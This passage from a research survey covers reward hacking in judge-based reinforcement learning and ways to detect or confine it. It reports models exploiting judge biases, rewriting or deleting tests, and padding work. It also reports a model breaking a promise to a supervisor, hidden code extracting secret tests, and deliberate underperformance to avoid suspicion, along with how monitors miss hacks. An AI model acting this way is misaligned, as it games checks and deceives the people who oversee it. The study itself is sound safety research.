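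The measure depends on the policy writing good replies when it can read the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's replies a score of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without it. Replies written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they served as a fixed target. When the policy started gaining reward from the judge's mistakes, it stopped moving closer to that target.

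In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But stopping there preserved little extra panel reward. Across three sizes of policy trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the narrowest gap lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, while stopping at the highest training score, near the end of training, lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

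The gap cannot reveal a bad rubric, because it is measured against replies written to satisfy that rubric. In the GPT-OSS-120B runs, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

### Planting a known bias

The testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, called CHERRL, gives the judge a known bias by setting

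proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b.

A judge with a rubric gives the clean score, and *b* is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the reply and 0 otherwise. The first judge may have its own biases, so its score is only a reference for quality.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. In each run they rewarded one of four features: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a strict output format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which exploitation became visible, and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies than in bad ones.

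| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Strict format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to accompany good replies, probably because training that reinforces good replies also reinforces the features they contain. Self-praise, which was more common in bad replies, took more than 450 steps to spread. There were only six runs, but the relation also held when the researchers repeated some of them with a larger or smaller bonus. A developer who had tried out these judges for 100 steps would have missed four of the six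 exploits.

The researchers suspect that the policy did not exploit the other two biases because it rarely produced the rewarded features. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw matters only if the policy happens to try it. Once the policy had tried an exploit, how fast it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, the policy produced the strict format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The strict format was the only feature that spread slowly.

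On tests of the skill being trained, four of the six policies that exploited the reward ended below the original model. The other two, the HealthBench policies rewarded for words and blessings, ended slightly above it but still did worse than a policy trained without the bonus. A general test can miss the harm. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean score.

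The researchers also tested a detector on these runs. The detector is an agent that reads the training log, compares early replies with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and then searches for the step where the change began. It saw the prompts, rubrics, replies and proxy scores, but not the clean scores. The best version found the exploit in all six runs and estimated where it began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploit in three runs. Because all six runs contained an exploit, the test did not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The approach is still promising for tasks without an answer key, because it needs only records that a developer can keep anyway.

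### Rubrics that change during training

A developer can respond to a new exploit by adding a criterion against it. Rezaei and colleagues automated this step with a method called OnlineRubrics. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A reply that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full score as a focused one.

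At each training step, OnlineRubrics compares eight pairs of replies to a prompt, with one reply in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new weighted criteria, such as avoiding excessive detail. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the original rubric.

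Rezaei and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of a fuller rubric. If the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

error in the training update ≤ G × Σ |weights of the missing criteria|.

The error is the distance between the update the rubric produces and the one the true reward would produce. *G* measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the limit. The formula assumes that the judge marks correctly and that the existing criteria have the right weights, so it accounts for missing criteria but not for marking errors.

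With the added criteria, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After a correction for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer replies probably account for much of the gain. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

The human-written criteria remain in the rubric throughout, which keeps the method tied to what people chose, but less so as the rubric grows. The general prompts had 10.4 human-written criteria on average, so eight additions would make up more than 40% of the list. No person approves the additions, and the model that writes them may overlook the same things as the judge.

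*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring method as well as the criteria during training. Every five steps, a designer model examines recent replies and their scores, looks for a fault in the scoring and proposes several repairs. It can rewrite a criterion, replace a graded score with a checklist or a penalty, or change how the parts of the score combine. For example, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower the total score of a reply that contains invented statistics, while a separate penalty can lower it a lot. The system then rescores the same replies under the old rules and each proposed version, and adopts a new version only if that version corrects the fault without disturbing the scores of good replies.

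EvoRS worked best in role-play, where it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score, averaged over three judge models, from 60.9 to 65.7. Two methods with fixed rubrics and two with changing criteria all ended between 58.6 and 60.0. In writing, EvoRS beat the best alternative by only 0.5 points, but predefined signs of reward hacking appeared in 6.5% of its replies, compared with 10.1% to 14.7% for the other trained models.

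Li and colleagues also took the final scoring system from EvoRS's role-play run and used it from the start of a new run. The resulting model scored 60.6, slightly below the untrained model. A scoring system that suits a trained policy may therefore be a poor guide for an untrained one.

EvoRS constrains its rubrics less than OnlineRubrics does, because the designer model determines what counts as a fault and nothing in the method keeps human-written criteria in place. Li and colleagues evaluated the results with judges that were not used in training, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to score well with its training judge. But these judges were all language models, which may share errors.

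Changing the rules also means that training scores can't be compared over time, so a developer should occasionally rescore replies from different stages of training with one fixed rubric.

### Checking an agent's process

Rubrics for chat replies mostly concern the final text. An agent also leaves a record of its steps, and a developer who can't verify the answer may be able to check some of those steps.

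Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, trained agents at the Chinese company Tencent to use a search tool and a code tool. Most of the company's questions had no stored answer. The researchers therefore split the agent into a planner, which calls the tools, and a second model, which writes the answer. They trained only the planner with reinforcement learning. A judge decides several times whether the tool calls have gathered everything the question requires, and

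reward = share of verdicts that say "complete" − penalties for repeated calls and tool errors.

A trajectory in the wrong format gets −1.

The researchers had people label 925 trajectories and compared two ways of judging them. The completeness check agreed with the labels on 74.6%, and a check of the final answer on 65.3%. They also report the F1 score, which is

2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + all errors).

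It was 84.6% for the completeness check and 76.2% for the answer check. The two measures imply that the completeness check correctly rejected about 42 trajectories and the answer check about 91. If both checks were tested against the same labels, as appears to be the case, the completeness check was more accurate because it accepted more good trajectories, even though it caught fewer than half of the bad ones. The test used a judge with 235 billion parameters, while training used one with 30 billion.

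The trained agents nevertheless improved on questions with known answers. On 855 Chinese questions that required tools, an 8-billion-parameter planner with an untrained answer writer got 51.6% right, compared with 45.2% for an agent of the same size trained on judgements of its final answers. Rewarding complete research can therefore help even when the judge is poor at detecting failure, at least in runs like these.

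### Repetition as a way to satisfy a judge

Checking more steps gives a policy more checks to exploit. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with tests of the finished program and scores for each stage of the work, such as finding a fault or confirming a repair. Code checks some of the conditions for a stage, and a judge decides those that require interpretation. If one condition is that the agent tried repeatedly to fix a problem, an agent can appear to meet it by running the same test command several times without changing anything.

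The researchers added simple code that penalises individual steps, such as repeating a command or running one that does nothing. These checks can only subtract reward, so a policy can't raise its score by triggering them.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the penalties. The original model solved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training raised this to 56.0% with the penalties and 49.4% without them. The model trained without penalties issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the original. It printed meaningless text and reread the same files, which filled its context window. This behaviour almost disappeared with the penalties.

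The policy learned these rituals even though part of its reward came from real tests. This may be because of how GRPO treats groups in which every attempt fails. The test result is then −1 for every attempt, and the stage mark adds or subtracts 0.2, so steps get −0.8 in a stage that passes and −1.2 in one that fails. If half of the steps belong to stages that pass, dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The small weight of 0.2 doesn't limit the stage mark's influence, because nothing else separates the attempts. A penalised step, such as a repeated command, gets a reward of at most −1 in this scheme. That is about the group's average here, so the step gets no positive advantage even if the judge passes the stage.

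The penalties cover only the behaviours the researchers listed. A policy might learn to evade the repetition check by changing a command slightly each time. The penalties are also easier to apply to coding than to conversation, where an agent sometimes needs to ask a customer the same question twice.

### Writing a rubric from known failures

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used a ground-truth check to write a rubric for situations where the check is unavailable. They labelled trajectories from *τ-bench* as successes or failures by comparing databases. A 7-billion-parameter model then judged the trajectories and revised its rubric based on its mistakes. After about 200 judgements, the researchers froze the best rubric and tested it on new tasks without access to the database.

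The new rubric has five criteria, including that the agent fulfils the request and that its tools return no errors. In one test case, a booking tool returned a message that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The same judge passed the attempt when given a general rubric and failed it when given the new one.

Of 52 failed attempts, the judge passed 9 with the general rubric and 6 with the new one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many, and the difference in overall agreement with the database was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). With each rubric, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 successful attempts. As a training reward, the new rubric would therefore give successful attempts an average of 0.2 and failed ones 0.115. The difference of 0.085 compares with 0.027 for the general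 rubric and 1 for the database check. Quinn and colleagues did not train an agent on either rubric.

### Which checks survive a pipeline change

None of these studies changed the agent's tools or data sources during training. The table gives the results one would expect based on the information each check uses.

| Check | A change it should survive | A change that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion that requires a fact, such as the 30-day limit | A new search tool | A new refund policy |
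| A criterion against unsupported claims | Reworded passages | A new tool whose output the judge does not receive |
| The self-internalization gap | A new judge | A new system prompt, which makes earlier values incomparable |
| A judge of complete tool use | Renamed tools | A search that thoroughly covers an outdated archive |
| Penalties for repeated commands | A reworded task | A tool that the agent must call repeatedly, for example to see whether a long job has finished |
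| Criteria learned from failed attempts | A new type of request | A tool that fails without an error message |

Rubrics that change during training may adapt to some of these changes, but OnlineRubrics finds new criteria by comparing replies from two versions of the model, so it is better suited to detecting the effects of training than changes made by the company. For example, if the search starts returning expired company policies, both versions will quote them and the comparison will show no difference.

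A rubric learned from failures is easy to update as long as the ground-truth check still works. After a tool change, the developer of a booking agent can collect new trajectories, label them by comparing databases and have the model revise the criteria. For an agent that writes research reports, experts would have to label the trajectories, and do so again whenever a change to the tools or sources produced a new kind of failure.

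## What a model learns from a reward that can be gamed

Replacing a flawed scoring function does not undo what the policy has already learned from it. If the policy learned only a trick that the old function rewarded, further training should remove it, but something more general may continue to cause harm after the replacement, even on tasks the old function never scored.

The narrowest thing a model can learn from a reward that can be gamed is a habit tied to one scoring function, such as quoting a passage in every reply. It might also learn a general tendency to exploit scorers, and try similar shortcuts wherever its work is graded. Or it might become reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

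Suppose the developer of the support agent replaces the code that rewarded quoting with a judge that checks facts but overrates confident replies. The predictions in the table follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

| What the agent learned from the old score | Just after the replacement | After training on the new score |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of quoting passages | Still quotes in every reply | Quotes less if quoting no longer pays |
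| A general tendency to exploit scorers | Tries shortcuts like those that worked before | Finds the judge's weakness for confidence sooner than a new model would |
| Reward-seeking | Changes as soon as something indicates what the judge rewards | Gets facts right where it expects the judge to notice, and bluffs elsewhere |

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat in CoastRunners exploited its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a coding model may leave the unit tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch any tampering. That model is reward-seeking but does nothing wrong, so a developer who sees only its supervised behaviour can't distinguish it from a model that does what the developer intends.

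### Shortcuts that carry over to other tasks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of a general tendency. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Countdown-Code, a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns its solution and the test that checks it, and gets full reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test so that anything passes.

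The researchers then gave the model LeetCode programming problems in a similar format. Before they removed what it had learned from detected cheating (by a method described below), it cheated on 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It most often cheated by writing the visible test's expected answers into its code, which was not possible in the number puzzle. But in four of five versions with less similar prompts, its rate of cheating stayed within about two percentage points of the starting model's.

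Højmark and colleagues cite research in which training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave on prompts unlike those used in training. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an attempt to find out how badly a reward-seeking model could behave without human intervention. Ward and colleagues cite the same project as evidence that reward hacking could generalise to autonomous cyberattacks. Anthropic's researchers were trying to produce a misaligned model, so their result indicates that such behaviour is possible but not how often ordinary training on a faulty score leads to it.

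### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

To detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the grader had a particular preference. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how models respond, so the model had no described responses to imitate.

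A single belief would have been ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might adopt the style to please the grader, or because it infers that users like it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − share of *f* when users prefer *f*.

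The gap is positive for a model that follows its grader and negative for one that follows its users. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, between the grader and an invented EU law. They used three style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

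In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
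|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the leadership wanted honesty made little difference when the grader wanted completion. It nearly stopped lying when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

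The o3 results concern the amount of reinforcement learning, not the quality of the reward. More relevant evidence on rewards that can be gamed comes from two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks whose tests the models could edit. Both learned to edit the tests. The average grader gap on one matter of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than how to edit them. But the comparison was with the models before this training, not with models trained on the same tasks with tests they couldn't edit, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general.

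In one check of the method, researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in all four evaluations for two of the models, but in only one evaluation for the model trained to please users. The o3 evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and uncertain in a set of agentic coding exercises, the evaluation closest to ordinary agent work. A released model would also have had safety training.

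*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt, made during a course, to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

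### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model that works out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task, whereas a trick specific to one task earns reward only when that task comes up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

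In a made-up example, a run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among several environments. Each environment has its own trick, which starts at odds of 1 to 100 relative to the intended behaviour, while reward-seeking starts at 1 to a million. A strategy's odds double with every 50 updates in which it is rewarded.

| Environments | Updates in each | Final odds of each local trick | Final odds of reward-seeking |
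|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | About 10,500 to 1 | About 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 500 | About 10 to 1 | About 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 200 | About 1 to 6 | About 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 to 25 | About 1 to 1 |

With one environment, the trick easily outgrows reward-seeking because it started out far more likely. With five, each trick is reinforced too rarely to spread, but reward-seeking grows as much as before. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking dominates by the end if there is enough variety, however unlikely it was at the start. The variety needed follows a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies it by about the same factor.

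A developer who replaces a flawed scoring function every 200 updates with one that has a different flaw is, in effect, training in five environments. The policy would not have time to learn any single trick well, but learning to work out what the current function rewards would help it in all five. Frequent replacement could therefore remove the habits but encourage this more general behaviour, which would be harder to detect, although this conclusion is an inference.

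Replacing a flawed scoring function with an accurate one should still reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking. Doing what the developer intends also works across environments, and reward-seeking earns more only where a scoring function rewards something else. A reward-seeking policy also needs clues about what a new function rewards. It may find them in a visible test or a grading script, but it can find a flaw that leaves no clues in its surroundings only by trial and error.

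### Whether the newest models cheat less

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report which found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. One might expect the opposite if training increasingly produced models that exploit their scorers. The drop would also be a quick change, since Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026 the evaluation group METR recorded its highest detected cheating rate for any public model on its standard agent software. That model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. In November, in the chess experiment described earlier, GPT-6 Astra still used the engine in all 20 of its games under the original wording.

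A lower rate of cheating means users get fewer faked results, but it has several possible explanations. The models may now do what developers intend, or they may have learned that graders catch cheating, which Meinke describes as reward-seeking without hacking. They may also cheat in ways that are harder to spot. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

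Any cheating rate includes only the cheating that somebody recognised. Efroni (2026) observes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at recognising it. Efroni therefore extends the method of Roth and colleagues, planting shortcuts in realistic command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

Researchers could plant shortcuts to detect cheating even on tasks without a ground-truth check. For example, a log can show that an agent writing a research report opened a hidden file containing the grading rubric, even though no program can check whether the report is good. But an agent can also raise its score by padding the report or stating doubtful claims confidently, and neither requires a forbidden action. A fall in detected cheating on complex tasks is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped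 gaming scores on tasks without a ground-truth check.

### Confining what a model learns from detected hacks

Penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a policy to use hacks the monitor misses. In Ward and colleagues' number puzzle, the monitor recognised only one hack, which was rewriting the test so that anything passes. When the researchers penalised the attempts it flagged, the model stopped using that hack, but on about 26% of attempts it deleted the part of the test that requires each number to be used once. The monitor flagged nothing, so a developer who relied on it could have concluded that the model was honest.

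Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters an attempt updates. The researchers freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget". An attempt that the monitor doesn't flag updates both sets. A flagged attempt updates only the forget set, at double strength. After training, the researchers delete the forget set. A flag never lowers an attempt's score, so hiding hacks from the monitor doesn't increase the policy's reward.

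GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a group contains a flagged hack and an honest success that each score 1, and two failures that each score 0. With the usual mean of 0.5, the three unflagged attempts, which form the retain set, would have advantages of +1, −1 and −1, so training would discourage them more than it encouraged them. GRAFT uses the mean of the unflagged attempts only, which is 1/3, so the advantages become +1.33, −0.67 and −0.67 and sum to zero.

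The retain set has to work alone after training, so the researchers also train it alone on "anchor" tasks, which here are LeetCode problems where cheating is impossible.

The model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles before the researchers deleted the forget set and on 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. After the deletion, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model in a version where cheating was impossible. It did not learn the kinds of hack that the monitor couldn't recognise. In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did equally well. In this method, the developer adds an instruction during training that invites the bad behaviour, then removes it afterwards.

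The researchers also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and got a bonus for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. GRAFT reduced both the detected and the undetected hacks more than any other method they tried, though the model often did worse at the task than it did with a penalty.

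A larger test used no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding work, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacked examples. When prompted to cheat, the model did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on data with every hack removed cheated on roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most of the methods compared produced little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

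It is unclear why the method also suppresses hacks that the monitor misses. In the number puzzle, part of the reason may be that a policy already earning full reward from a detected hack gains little by trying another. That can't explain the result of the imitation experiment, where the examples were fixed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set may learn features common to many kinds of hack, and so take up most of what the model learns from undetected ones. They call their evidence for this weak.

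### Hacks that nobody can recognise

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe these experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. The monitors used in reinforcement learning were rules rather than language-model judges, and the tasks took a single turn. The researchers also chose environments in which penalties were known to fail. Anchor tasks may also be hard to find, and without them performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy environments.

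The main difficulty in using GRAFT on a task without a ground-truth check is that it needs a monitor that recognises at least some hacks. If the monitor never flagged anything, GRAFT would apply every update to both sets of parameters. Ward and colleagues ran this case as a control in the number puzzle, and the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after they deleted the forget set.

Some hacks on open-ended tasks are easy to recognise. A developer training a research agent could flag invented citations, or text that imitates the judge's commentary, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. GRAFT might then suppress subtler hacks too, but only if what the forget set learns from invented citations carries over to, for example, overconfident claims. Ward and colleagues say that the method fails without this carry-over, which they could measure because they knew the true reward in their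 experiments. Wang's judges accepted fluent solutions with a wrong sum, which would be a hard case because they have little in common with a rewritten test.

Like a judge that checks for unsupported claims, a monitor for invented citations would flag honest work if it didn't receive the results of a new search tool. Training would then stop updating the retain set on good reports that cite sources, and deleting the forget set would remove part of what the agent had learned about using the new tool. GRAFT also doesn't protect against a reward-seeking model that behaves well because it expects supervision, since its attempts contain nothing for a monitor to flag.
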